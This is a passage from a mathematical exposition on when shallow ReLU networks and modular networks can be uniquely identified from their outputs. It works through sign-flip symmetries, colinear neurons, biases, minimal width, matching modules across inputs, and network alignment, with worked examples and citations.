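A flipped partner of neuron i therefore contributes aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x) − aᵢwᵢ·x. If S is the set of flipped neurons, the student's output is the teacher's output minus (sum of aᵢwᵢ over S)·x, so the two networks agree everywhere exactly when that sum is zero. This is equivalent to the third statement of the theorem, because flipping the neurons in S lowers the sum of aᵢwᵢ over all neurons by twice the sum over S.

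Another way to see the result is to write ReLU(u) as ½|u| + ½u. The network then becomes

f(x) = ½·(a₁|w₁·x| + … + a_h|w_h·x|) + ½·(a₁w₁ + … + a_hw_h)·x.

Flipping the sign of a weight row doesn't change the absolute values. All the information about the rows' signs is in a single vector, the sum of the weight rows multiplied by their output weights. This vector can be found by comparing outputs at opposite inputs, since f(x) − f(−x) equals its dot product with x. If the weight rows are linearly independent, solving a system of linear equations gives the signs. With more neurons than inputs, the signs may still be unique, but finding them can require searching through combinations.

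### When neurons can flip

A group of neurons can flip together only if its products aᵢwᵢ sum to zero. One neuron cannot flip alone, because its product is not zero. Two neurons would need opposite products, which would make their weight rows colinear. Without biases, the smallest group that can flip therefore has three neurons, and their weight rows must be linearly dependent.

Generic networks have no group of neurons whose linear terms cancel after a sign flip. A network with h neurons has 2^h − 1 non-empty groups, and the terms cancel for a given group only if its weights satisfy one equation for every input coordinate. With probability one, weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy none of these finitely many sets of equations. Apart from positive rescaling, ten generic ReLU neurons can then only be reordered, which gives about 3.6 million equivalent settings, compared with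 3.7 billion for ten tanh neurons. Grillo and Montúfar use the same flip identity for the last hidden layer of a deep network, where their rank condition guarantees that the linear terms cannot cancel.

*Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, 2020) gives an exception with two versions of a network, each with three hidden neurons whose outgoing weights are all 1. At the input (2, −1), they compute the following.

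| | Version A | Value | Version B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | ReLU(x₁) | 2 | ReLU(−x₁) | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | ReLU(x₂) | 0 | ReLU(−x₂) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | 0 | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1 |
| Output | | 2 | | 2 |

The products in version A are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which sum to zero, so the two versions agree at every input. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other. The difference matters when explaining the network by its active neurons, because at this input only neuron 1 is active in version A, while only neurons 2 and 3 are active in version B. Away from the three lines where neurons switch, each neuron is active in exactly one of the two versions.

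A slight change to the weights breaks the symmetry. If neuron 3 has an outgoing weight of 1.1 in both versions, version A still gives 2 at (2, −1), but version B gives 2.1. A second output can also break the symmetry, because a flip has to leave every output unchanged. If the network also outputs the activation of neuron 1, that output is ReLU(x₁) in version A and ReLU(−x₁) in version B.

Petzka and colleagues note that exceptional cases can matter even when they hold only approximately. Such near-exceptions become more likely as the number of neurons grows. With 30 neurons, two inputs and random products of length about one, there are about a billion groups of neurons, and the products in some group will typically sum to within a thousandth of zero. Flipping that group's signs changes the function's slope by less than a thousandth. The signs are therefore unique in theory, but an observer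 would need very precise outputs to determine them all.

### What colinear rows change

Two neurons with positively colinear rows merge into one. For example,

2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(2x) = 8·ReLU(x),

and any outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ with a₁ + 2a₂ = 8 give the same function. Only the combined strength is recoverable. This is a continuous hidden symmetry, so even local uniqueness fails.

Negatively colinear rows are more complicated. Let the first neuron's total be u and the second's be −αu, where α is positive. By the identity for ReLU(−u),

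a_k·ReLU(u) + a_l·ReLU(−αu) = (a_k + α·a_l)·ReLU(u) − α·a_l·u.

The pair is equivalent to one ReLU neuron plus a linear function. Schug and colleagues print the merged coefficient as a_k − α·a_l, but the sign is wrong and it should be a_k + α·a_l. For example, when a_k = a_l = α = 1, the correct formula gives 2·ReLU(u) − u, which is |u|, while the printed one gives −u. The error comes from writing ReLU(u) − u as −ReLU(−u) instead of ReLU(−u). It recurs a few lines later, where they reverse the outgoing weights of flipped neurons. Their theorem correctly keeps the sign of the outgoing weight, and its proof does not use these formulas.

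Other neurons may be able to absorb the linear function. In the network

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

the last two neurons form a negatively colinear pair that computes −x₁ − x₂. Flipping the first two neurons produces exactly this linear function, so the whole network equals ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂). At (1, −2), for instance, both expressions give 2. Two of the four neurons are superfluous, and a four-neuron student could use them in infinitely many ways.

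A network can sometimes be recovered even when two of its weight rows are negatively colinear, as the two neurons of |x| in the opening section show. The condition on the rows is therefore sufficient for the theorem but not necessary for uniqueness.

### Adding biases

A bias b acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the relevant row is the extended row (w, b). Two neurons share a hyperplane only if their extended rows are colinear. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) have the same weight but different biases. Without biases they would merge, but with them the function has separate breakpoints at 0 and 1. Stock and Gribonval call two neurons in a layer twins if their extended rows are colinear, and the condition that there are no twins replaces the condition on the weight rows. The proof needs little change, because a parallel hyperplane never meets the one under study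 and so doesn't restrict the choice of x₀.

Flipping is somewhat easier if the output also has a bias. A flipped neuron contributes aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) − aᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). The products aᵢwᵢ of the flipped group must still sum to zero, but the products aᵢbᵢ can have any sum B, because adding B to the output bias restores the function. Without an output bias, B must also be zero.

The smallest group that can flip now has two neurons, because two neurons can have opposite weight rows but different hyperplanes. An example is the function that falls until the input reaches 0, stays flat until 1 and then rises. Its two neurons have weights of −1 and 1, and the opening section shows two ways to write it.

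Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

= ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

The weight rows on the left sum to zero and the biases sum to −4, so the output bias falls from −6 to −10. At (0, 0) both sides give −6, and at (5, 0) both give −3.

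The three lines in this example form a triangle, so no two are parallel and they do not all pass through one point. Ramakrishnan uses the example against a lemma by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), who had inferred uniqueness from geometric conditions of this kind. These conditions concern where neurons switch, but whether a group can flip also depends on the sizes of the slope changes. Changing a single outgoing weight would make this network unique without moving any line.

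Biases also create a continuous symmetry. Stock and Gribonval write the function x as

x = ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t,

which holds for every number t. The two neurons are negative twins whose slope changes cancel, so their shared breakpoint leaves no mark on the function and can slide anywhere. If the architecture has no output bias, t has to be zero and the ambiguity disappears.

The range of inputs on which the function is known matters more when the network has biases. A bias-free network satisfies f(λx) = λ·f(x) for every positive λ, so its values in a small ball around the origin determine it everywhere. A network with biases lacks this property, so a bounded set of inputs may miss some of the creases.

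Stock and Gribonval show that the outputs of a network with one hidden layer on some bounded set of inputs determine the network up to permutation and positive rescaling if and only if it has no twins and no non-empty group of neurons whose products of outgoing and incoming weights sum to zero for every output. If the network has twins, then for any bounded set, a different network can match it there, as with |x|. If it has a zero-sum group, negating the incoming weights and biases of that group leaves the function unchanged once the output biases are adjusted.

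If the second requirement fails but the network has no twins and no neuron with all-zero incoming or outgoing weights, the network is still locally unique. Stock and Gribonval prove that, for a network with n inputs and h hidden neurons, some set of at most (n + 1)(h + 1) input points is then enough to distinguish it from all nearby networks except rescaled copies. The three-neuron example has two inputs, so it needs at most 12 points. These points need not rule out its flipped version, which is not nearby.

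### How many neurons a function needs

Schug and colleagues call a network irreducible if no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. Stock and Gribonval use the same word for a network without a zero-sum group. The three-neuron example is irreducible in the first sense, because its three creases require at least three neurons, but not in the second.

For bias-free networks, non-zero outgoing weights and non-colinear rows guarantee that no smaller network exists, because each neuron then makes a crease that no other neuron makes. Colinear rows call for a finer test. Schug and colleagues propose four conditions:

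- No outgoing weight is zero.
- No two weight rows are positively colinear.
- At most one pair of weight rows is negatively colinear.
- If neurons k and l form such a pair, no group of other neurons has products that sum to −a_kw_k or to −a_lw_l.

They state that a network is irreducible if and only if it meets all four. The first two conditions are indeed necessary, but the list as a whole is not correct in either direction. The function |x₁| + |x₂| needs four neurons, and the obvious network for it has two negatively colinear pairs, so an irreducible network can break the third condition. In the other direction, the network

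ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

meets all four conditions but is reducible, since it equals

ReLU(−x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two neurons of the first network compute x₂ − x₁. Flipping ReLU(x₁) to ReLU(−x₁) absorbs −x₁, and the remaining x₂ equals ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The fourth condition does not cover the case in which the other neurons absorb part of the linear function and one additional neuron supplies the rest. This does not affect the uniqueness theorem, which assumes non-colinear rows.

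A correct test was already available from Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*. It covers networks with biases and one output, and it works from the function instead of from a particular set of weights. Suppose the function has creases along n different hyperplanes, with n at least 1. Put one ReLU neuron on each hyperplane, facing an arbitrary side, with the strength needed to reproduce the crease. What remains of the function is linear, and its slope r is unique once the sides have been chosen. Turning a neuron to face the other side adds the neuron's product aᵢwᵢ to r. Trying every combination of sides gives up to 2^n possible remainders, and three cases follow:

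1. If some combination makes r zero, n neurons are enough.
2. If no combination does so, but one makes r perpendicular to one of the hyperplanes, the function needs n + 1 neurons. The additional neuron goes on that hyperplane and faces the opposite way from the neuron already there.
3. Otherwise the function needs n + 2 neurons. Two neurons facing opposite ways can always supply a linear function.

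With one input, every slope is a multiple of every other non-zero slope, so the third case never arises. Dereich and Kassing also count the networks of the smallest width that compute the function, treating networks that differ only by permutation or positive rescaling as the same. In the first case there is one network for every combination of sides that makes r zero. The counts for four of the functions above are as follows.

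| Function | Creases | Smallest width | Different networks of that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| ReLU(−x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| \|x₁\| + \|x₂\| | 2 | 4 | Infinitely many |

The third function is unique at its smallest width although two of its neurons are negatively colinear. The last one shows that smallest width does not guarantee uniqueness. One can write it as 2·ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − x₁ − x₂ and let two neurons supply the linear part:

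−x₁ − x₂ = ReLU(t − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − t) − t.

As in Stock and Gribonval's example, t can be any number. Sussmann's theorem shows that a tanh network with one hidden layer has the smallest width if and only if it is unique up to permutation and sign. A ReLU network can have the smallest width without being unique in this sense.

### Overlapping classifications

Petzka and colleagues began with the hypothesis that ReLU networks would behave like tanh networks. After removing idle neurons and merging positively colinear ones, they expected only permutation and positive rescaling to remain. A network with six neurons refutes this:

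ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = 0.

No two of these neurons are active on the same set of inputs, but the network outputs zero for every input. The network is version A of the three-neuron example minus version B.

They therefore added a third reduction, which replaces every pair of neurons that share a hyperplane but are active on opposite sides of it with one ReLU neuron and a linear function, then combines all the linear functions into one. Two fully reduced networks with the same function then differ by permutations, positive rescalings and flips, where each flip moves a linear term into or out of the combined linear function. A corollary shows that only permutation and positive rescaling are left in the ordinary case, where neither network has idle neurons, neurons that share a hyperplane, or a group of neurons whose weighted totals aᵢ(wᵢ·x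 + bᵢ) sum to a constant.

The results carry over to leaky ReLU with slope μ for negative pre-activations u. Flipping a neuron then leaves a linear term of (1 + μ)u instead of u, and the rest of the argument is the same. At μ = −1 the activation becomes the absolute value, so the linear term vanishes and flipping any neuron leaves the network's output unchanged.

Ramakrishnan's classification covers all networks with one hidden layer, including those with idle or colinear neurons. It puts each parameter setting into a standard form by removing idle neurons, merging positively colinear ones and rescaling the outgoing weights to 1 or −1. A short program in the paper does this. To compare two settings, one can subtract one network from the other and reduce the difference in the same way. The settings compute the same function exactly when nothing is left, or when the remaining neurons form opposite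 pairs whose linear functions and the difference in output biases sum to zero. For networks with several outputs, this must hold for each one.

Ramakrishnan also proves that generic settings are unique up to permutation and positive rescaling. The main theorem states only that such settings are dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any setting. A dense set can still be negligibly small, but the proof also shows that every exception satisfies one of finitely many polynomial equations. The explicit condition in the proof is stricter than necessary, since it requires that no group of the products aᵢwᵢ sums to zero even if some of them are subtracted instead of added. The network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) fails this condition because (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = 0, but it is unique by Stock and Gribonval's theorem because no group of its products sums to zero by addition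 alone.

The classifications differ in which networks they cover and what they require.

| Result | Biases | Requirements | Freedom beyond permutation and positive rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petzka and colleagues, corollary | Yes | On both networks: no idle neurons, different hyperplanes, no group whose totals sum to a constant | None |
| Stock and Gribonval | Yes | On one network: no twins, no zero-sum group | None, even from some bounded set |
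| Dereich and Kassing | Yes | Smallest possible width | Choices of side that cancel the linear remainder, and sometimes a sliding pair |
| Schug and colleagues | No | On the teacher: non-zero outgoing weights, non-colinear rows; equal widths | Flips of zero-sum groups |
| Ramakrishnan | Yes | None | Flips, merging and idle neurons |

The earlier papers had already proved theorems of this kind for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, although Schug and colleagues describe theirs as the first to their knowledge. Dereich and Kassing's result contains the equal-width theorem as a special case. A teacher that satisfies the equal-width theorem's conditions has h different hyperplanes and therefore the smallest possible width, and the students that match it correspond to the combinations of sides that leave no linear remainder. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*,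 from 2021, also cites an existing uniqueness condition for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

Schug and colleagues add a version for students wider than the teacher, although a lemma by Dereich and Kassing already determines which creases such a student must have. Their more distinctive contribution is to apply the theorem separately to each task's network and then show that a single matching of neurons must work for all the tasks.

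## Matching the outputs of whole modules across inputs

The theorem for single ReLU neurons matches weight rows. A subnetwork with several layers has no single row to match, but its output can be matched instead. Suppose a teacher and a student each contain M such subnetworks, or modules, and an observer can read every module's output. Even if the student's module outputs equal the teacher's up to order and sign at every input, the student may have different modules, because the order and signs that work at one input can fail at another.

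### A matching that changes between inputs

Take a teacher whose two modules output x₁ and x₂, and a student whose modules output the larger and the smaller of these numbers.

| Input | Teacher: x₁, x₂ | Student: max, min | Order that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | Same |
| (1, 3) | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | Swapped |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | Either |

The student's modules are ordinary ReLU subnetworks, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The sums of the module outputs agree, but no single ordering of the modules makes their individual outputs match on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂. Someone who tested only inputs with x₁ > x₂ would conclude that the student's first module outputs x₁, which is false when x₁ < x₂.

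The sign that matches two modules can also change between inputs. For example, the modules x and |x| agree up to sign at every input, but the matching sign is positive when x > 0 and negative when x < 0.

### Why one matching is enough for analytic modules

With M modules there are 2^M·M! ways to choose an order and signs, just as for M tanh neurons. If the modules are continuous, the set of inputs at which a given choice matches the student to the teacher is closed, meaning it contains its boundary. By assumption, the sets for all the choices together cover the input space.

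At least one of these sets must then contain a small ball. If none did, some ball would miss the first set entirely, a smaller ball inside it would also miss the second, and so on through the finite list. The last ball would miss every set, which is impossible. So a single matching holds throughout some ball.

Extending the matching beyond the ball requires the modules to be analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them near every input. Tanh, the logistic function, GELU and polynomials are all analytic, and so is any subnetwork built from them. An analytic function that is zero on a ball is zero on the whole connected domain around it. The difference between each student module and its signed partner is zero on the ball, so the two match at every input.

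A tanh module is analytic on the entire input space, so its outputs on one ball of observed inputs determine it everywhere, even if gaps separate the rest of the data into clusters.

Smoothness alone does not guarantee that the same matching between modules works for every input. Let B(t) be e^(−1/t) for positive t and 0 otherwise. This function is infinitely differentiable but not analytic at zero. Suppose a teacher has modules B(x) + B(−x) and 0, and a student has modules B(x) and B(−x). Their outputs agree up to order at every x, but the matching swaps at x = 0.

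The argument also holds only if the outputs match exactly. The function 0.1·ln(e^(10x₁) + e^(10x₂)) is analytic and exceeds max(x₁, x₂) by at most 0.07. If a student's first module computes this function and its second computes x₁ + x₂ minus this function, the two outputs match x₁ and x₂ in some order to within 0.07 at every input, but the best order still depends on which of x₁ and x₂ is larger. An experiment with errors of that size could not rule out such a student.

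### Restrictions that work for ReLU modules

The argument does not apply to ReLU subnetworks because they are only piecewise linear, so their behaviour in one region does not determine their behaviour in the next. For example, x₁ and max(x₁, x₂) are equal only on the half-plane where x₁ ≥ x₂.

However, the matching can change only at inputs where two teacher outputs have the same absolute value or one output is zero. Call these inputs ties. Because the modules are continuous, both matchings hold on the border between two regions with different matchings, which is possible only at ties. If a path without ties connects every pair of tie-free inputs, one matching holds at all of them and, by continuity, at their limit points. In the example above, the ties form four lines through the origin, which cut the plane into eight wedges, and each wedge can have its own matching.

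Ties are rarer when each module has several outputs and a single sign applies to all of them. Two modules with two outputs each tie only where two equations hold at once. The set of such inputs typically has two dimensions fewer than the input space, so a path can go around it. With ReLU modules, such a path may not exist, because two modules might both output zero throughout a band that separates one part of the input space from another.

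Another restriction is to allow only modules whose behaviour on a small patch of inputs determines their behaviour everywhere. Single ReLU neurons meet this condition because, near any input where ReLU(w·x + b) is positive, the neuron's values determine w and b. A neuron that matches it there must therefore have the same weights and bias, so the two match everywhere.

### When only the sum is visible

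An observer often sees only the sum of the module outputs. This sum alone does not determine the modules, so recovering them requires restrictions on what each module can compute.

Suppose that the modules read different but overlapping inputs:

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = y₁(x₁, x₂) + y₂(x₂, x₃).

Pinkus (2012), in *Smoothness and uniqueness in ridge function representation*, uses this example to show how redundancy arises. Adding any function of x₂ to y₁ and subtracting it from y₂ leaves F unchanged. No other changes to y₁ and y₂ preserve F, because the two changes must cancel, and the change to y₁ cannot involve x₃, nor the change to y₂ involve x₁.

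Each module's response to its private input therefore remains identifiable. Subtracting F(0, x₂, x₃) from F(x₁, x₂, x₃) leaves y₁(x₁, x₂) − y₁(0, x₂), which is the effect of x₁ at each value of x₂. For F = x₁x₂ + x₂² + x₂x₃, the term x₁x₂ must belong to the first module and x₂x₃ to the second. The term x₂² could belong to either or be split between them.

The ambiguity grows with the overlap. If both modules receive the full input, as subnetworks in practice often do, any function can be moved from one to the other without changing their sum. Limiting the modules' size removes only some of this ambiguity. For example, if two modules each have one hidden layer of five ReLU neurons, their sum is a network with ten hidden neurons. The theorem for single neurons may identify all ten, but it doesn't determine which five belong together, and there are 126 ways to divide them into two groups of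 five.

Much more is recoverable when each module depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs. Such a module is a ridge function, which has the form g(a·x), where a is its direction. Pinkus proves that if two sums of m ridge functions agree everywhere and use the same m directions, no two of them colinear, then corresponding terms differ only by polynomials of degree at most m − 2. The functions need only satisfy a mild regularity condition, such as continuity.

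The proof subtracts one sum from the other and takes derivatives. Moving the input in a direction c perpendicular to a leaves g(a·x) unchanged, so the derivative along c removes that term. After m − 1 such derivatives, each chosen to remove a different term, only the last term is left, and its (m − 1)th derivative must be zero. The term is therefore a polynomial of degree at most m − 2. (A separate argument shows that the differences are smooth enough to differentiate, even if the original functions were not.)

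With two modules, only a constant can move. With three, a linear function can move if the directions are dependent, because u + v − (u + v) = 0. With four, quadratic functions can move as well:

(u + v)² + (u − v)² − 2u² − 2v² = 0.

If the directions are linearly independent, only constants can be moved between modules without changing their sum, however many modules there are. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, a 2018 paper, removes this freedom by requiring every module to output zero when its projection is zero. One can then recover each module by changing the input so that only its projection changes. For F(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₁ + x₂), the inputs (t, −t) keep the second projection at zero, and g₂(0) = 0, so F(t, −t) = g₁(t).

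Pinkus's theorem also implies that if a direction occurs in only one of two equal sums, its term must be a polynomial. The direction of any non-polynomial module can therefore be recovered up to a non-zero factor, which the module's function can absorb. For modules made of ReLU neurons, the terms are piecewise linear, and a piecewise linear polynomial has degree at most one. So only linear functions and constants can move between them, however many modules there are. Flipping the sign of a single neuron is an example, because ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) differ by u.

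Statisticians call sums of ridge functions additive index models. Yuan (2011), in *On the Identifiability of Additive Index Models*, proves that the model is identifiable if the directions are linearly independent and at most one of the functions is quadratic. With two quadratic functions, the model is no longer identifiable, as the example of the interchangeable pairs of squaring neurons showed, but Yuan shows that the non-quadratic functions and their directions can still be identified.

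Much less has been proved about modules that each read several unknown projections. Pinkus (2015), in *Identifying Functions and Directions*, could analyse only the case of a single module. For known projections, Pinkus extends the polynomial bound to modules that read d projections each, but the 2d projections read by any two modules must be linearly independent. This is impossible if d is more than half the number of inputs.

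### Sums of images with unknown inputs

A related problem is to recover modules from the images they produce together, without knowing their inputs. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) study two-ball images, each the sum of two one-ball images. A separate module draws each ball from its position. The learner is given only the two-ball images and trains an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image as a sum of module outputs. Each decoder module reads its own block of the list, so the overlap problem does not arise.

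Their theorem shows that if the reconstruction is perfect, every learned module can be paired with a true one. Paired modules produce the same images, except that they may differ by a constant image and in how their input numbers encode the position. These constant images sum to zero across the modules. The theorem assumes that the true modules are sufficiently nonlinear, which for two balls with two coordinates each requires at least ten output values, far fewer than the 12,288 in a 64 × 64 colour picture.

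The proof first establishes a pairing near each set of positions, then must show that the pairing is the same everywhere. It uses the derivatives of the map from learned numbers to true positions where the earlier argument used outputs. These derivatives form an invertible matrix that changes continuously, and at each point its non-zero entries follow one pairing of blocks. If the pairing changed along a path, the matrix would have to fit two pairings at once, which is impossible for an invertible matrix. The pairing can therefore change only if the observed positions fall into disconnected sets.

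The proof needs more than a constant pairing. If the observed values of two factors form a C shape, for example, a learned number could depend on the first factor in one way along the upper arm and in another along the lower arm. Lachapelle and colleagues exclude this by assuming that each module gives different outputs for different inputs. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) instead proposes a condition on the shape of the set of factor values. The theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues also assumes that the decoder has continuous second derivatives, so it does not cover ReLU decoders.

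In experiments on images of balls, additive decoders recovered the balls' positions much better than non-additive decoders, although both reconstructed the images with very small errors. A score out of 100 measured how well the learned blocks predicted the true ones under the best pairing. When the balls moved only vertically, additive decoders averaged 91.5 and non-additive decoders 70.6. When the balls moved independently in two dimensions, the averages were 92.2 and 53.9. Additive decoders scored lower when the observed positions formed disconnected sets, as the theory predicts.

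### Finding the matching from recorded outputs

When module outputs are visible, the usual way to match modules is to run both networks on the same inputs, compute a similarity between each teacher module's outputs and each student module's outputs, such as the absolute value of their correlation, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Choosing the pairing is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in polynomial time (*Model Merging*, 2026), without trying all M! pairings.

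Suppose the similarities are as follows.

| | Student module 1 | Student module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher module 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teacher module 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both teacher modules are most similar to student module 1, so choosing the best partner for each separately would use that module twice. Taking the largest entry first and then the remaining pair gives 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00. The best assignment pairs them the other way and gives 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65.

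The algorithm always returns a pairing, even if no single pairing is right for all inputs. In the example of x₁ and x₂ against their maximum and minimum, all four correlations are about 0.61 when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so the two pairings tie. Repeating the matching on subsets of the inputs can reveal this problem. Among inputs with x₁ > x₂, x₁ has a correlation of 1 with the maximum, and among the remaining inputs x₂ does, so the correct pairing changes between the two subsets.

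Correlation can also miss a flipped ReLU neuron. If u is a standard Gaussian, ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) have a correlation of about −0.47 rather than −1. They are never active together, so their product averages zero. Each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, which gives a correlation of −0.399²/0.341. Taking absolute values does not fix this. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, a neuron whose weight row is at 53° to the original's has a correlation of about 0.53 with the original, so the algorithm could match the original to this unrelated neuron instead of the flipped one.

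One remedy is to subtract from each neuron's output its best linear prediction from the inputs. For Gaussian inputs, both ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) then become ½|u| minus a constant, so their correlation is 1. The correlation with the unrelated neuron falls to about 0.33. Another remedy is to compare the neurons' weight rows instead of their outputs, using the absolute value of the cosine similarity, which is 1 for the flipped neuron and about 0.6 for the unrelated one.

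### Aligning independently trained networks

The largest body of evidence on matching comes from networks trained separately on the same task, where the modules are usually single neurons. These networks do not compute exactly the same function, so the uniqueness theorems do not apply to them directly.

Recovering a known shuffle of a network's neurons is easier than matching two independently trained networks, because a shuffled copy has an exact partner for every neuron and an independently trained network may not. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026), an established weight-matching method and a new one both recovered every neuron's position in shuffled copies of three networks, including the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18.

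Researchers usually test a matching between independently trained networks by its effect on performance. They reorder the neurons of network B to match network A, then move in a straight line from A's weights to B's reordered weights. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this path exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at its ends. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that a low barrier between every pair of networks could mean either that each pair needs its own permutation or that one permutation per network works for all pairs at once. They argue that earlier experiments supported only the first, weaker claim.

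If neuron 4 of network A matches neuron 7 of network B, and neuron 7 of B matches neuron 2 of network C, then neuron 4 of A should match neuron 2 of C, but matching each pair separately does not guarantee this. Sharma and colleagues found that barriers among three networks shrank as the networks became wider, and they conjecture that one consistent set of permutations exists for sufficiently wide networks. They also found that a single permutation could align two networks throughout training, and that the permutation that aligned two trained networks still aligned them as both were repeatedly pruned.

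One can also force the matchings to be consistent. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes each hidden neuron by its incoming and outgoing weights, averages these descriptions across networks, and matches every network to the average. It then recomputes the average and repeats. All the matchings agree by construction, so their agreement is not evidence that the networks contain the same neurons.

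A low barrier is indirect evidence too, because it measures how well the blended weights perform, not what any particular neuron computes. A high barrier doesn't prove that the matching is wrong, either. *Model Merging* observes that barriers can remain even after good alignment, because the two networks' activations have different statistics. A failed search may also have missed the best weight-based matching, since finding it is NP-hard for a deep network.

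### An experiment on module input directions

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy et al.) tests whether training can find the input directions that the modules of a sum depend on. The target function is the sum of k modules divided by √k, where each module is a sum of sine waves in one projection u·x of the input. The student is a sum of ReLU subnetworks, each applied to one learned projection. With ten random directions in ten dimensions, the directions are linearly independent with probability one and no module is quadratic, so Yuan's theorem implies that exact knowledge of the function would determine the true directions.

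Gradient descent from a random start often fails to recover the modules, so the researchers first search for good starting directions. Fitting the data along wrong directions should take larger weights, so for each student module they start with a random direction and adjust it to reduce an estimate of the size of the weights needed. They then train all the parameters as usual.

In the recovery experiment, the student had 20 subnetworks for ten true modules and trained on 1,000 examples. For each learned direction, the researchers took the largest absolute cosine similarity with any true direction, then averaged these values. Students initialized with the special procedure aligned more closely with the true directions than randomly initialized students. The score rightly ignores length and sign, because a module's function can compensate for changes in either. But it does not require a one-to-one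 matching, so a student whose 20 directions all matched the same true direction would score a perfect 1 while missing the other nine. Random directions also score fairly high, since a random direction in ten dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.57 with the nearest of ten random targets.

The paper's test losses for three methods come from a different task, in which each of five modules receives the distance between the input and a fixed point.

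| Method | Test loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Modular network with the special starting procedure | 0.393 | 0.099 |
| Modular network with a random start | 0.555 | 0.136 |
| Single network without modules | 1.302 | 0.223 |

Both modular networks clearly did better than the single network. The difference between the two modular networks is about one standard error, so with five runs each it could easily be due to chance.

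A low test loss would not prove recovery. In another comparison on the original sine task, the researchers fixed the student's directions at the true ones. For low-dimensional inputs, students that learned their directions reached a lower test loss than students with the true directions.

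## Modules recombined across many tasks

A linear hypernetwork forms each task's weights as a weighted sum of shared blocks. Someone who observes only one task can't tell which blocks went into its network. Observing tasks that mix the same blocks in different proportions reveals much more, but only if the same matching of neurons works for every task.

### One network for each task

Schug and colleagues study a teacher with n inputs, h hidden neurons and M blocks Θ₁, …, Θ_M. Each task has a hidden code z = (z₁, …, z_M), called its recipe in the opening section, which gives the first-layer weights W = z₁Θ₁ + … + z_MΘ_M. The task's network f is a bias-free ReLU network like the one in the single-task theorem. Its weight rows w₁, …, w_h are the rows of W, and all tasks share the outgoing weights a₁, …, a_h.

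The student has the same form but never receives the code, so training has two nested loops. The inner loop searches for the code ẑ that best fits the current task, and the outer loop adjusts the blocks and outgoing weights to reduce the remaining error.

The theorems are easier to state if we group the weights by neuron instead of by block. Let Nᵢ be the matrix whose M columns are neuron i's rows in the M blocks. Then neuron i's weight row is wᵢ = Nᵢz, a linear function of the code z.

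### Why blocks can blend but neurons cannot

Take any invertible M × M matrix F, and give the student the tables NᵢF⁻¹. If it uses the code Fz wherever the teacher uses z, its weight rows are

NᵢF⁻¹Fz = Nᵢz,

which are exactly the teacher's. No set of tasks can rule out such a student, because it can reproduce every network the teacher can produce. The student in the opening section that stores A + B and A − B is an example.

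Neurons cannot blend in this way because the activation function acts on each of them separately. The blocks are merged into one matrix before the activation function acts, so no nonlinearity is applied to each block separately.

Restricting the codes could narrow the ambiguity. Schug and colleagues point to a related result on linear combinations of features, where a penalty that favours codes with few non-zero entries makes the individual features identifiable. Their own theorems do not restrict the student's codes in this way.

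### Conditions and conclusions of the two theorems

One theorem, on generalisation, gives conditions under which a student that is exact on the training tasks can also match the teacher on every other task. The other, on recovery, describes the blocks of a student that can match the teacher on almost every code. The formal versions for ReLU networks of equal width require the following.

| | Generalisation | Recovery |
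|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The distribution reaches every part of the input space | Same |
| Sizes | Student and teacher have equal numbers of blocks and of neurons, and there are no more blocks than inputs | Same |
| Teacher's outgoing weights | None is zero | None is zero |
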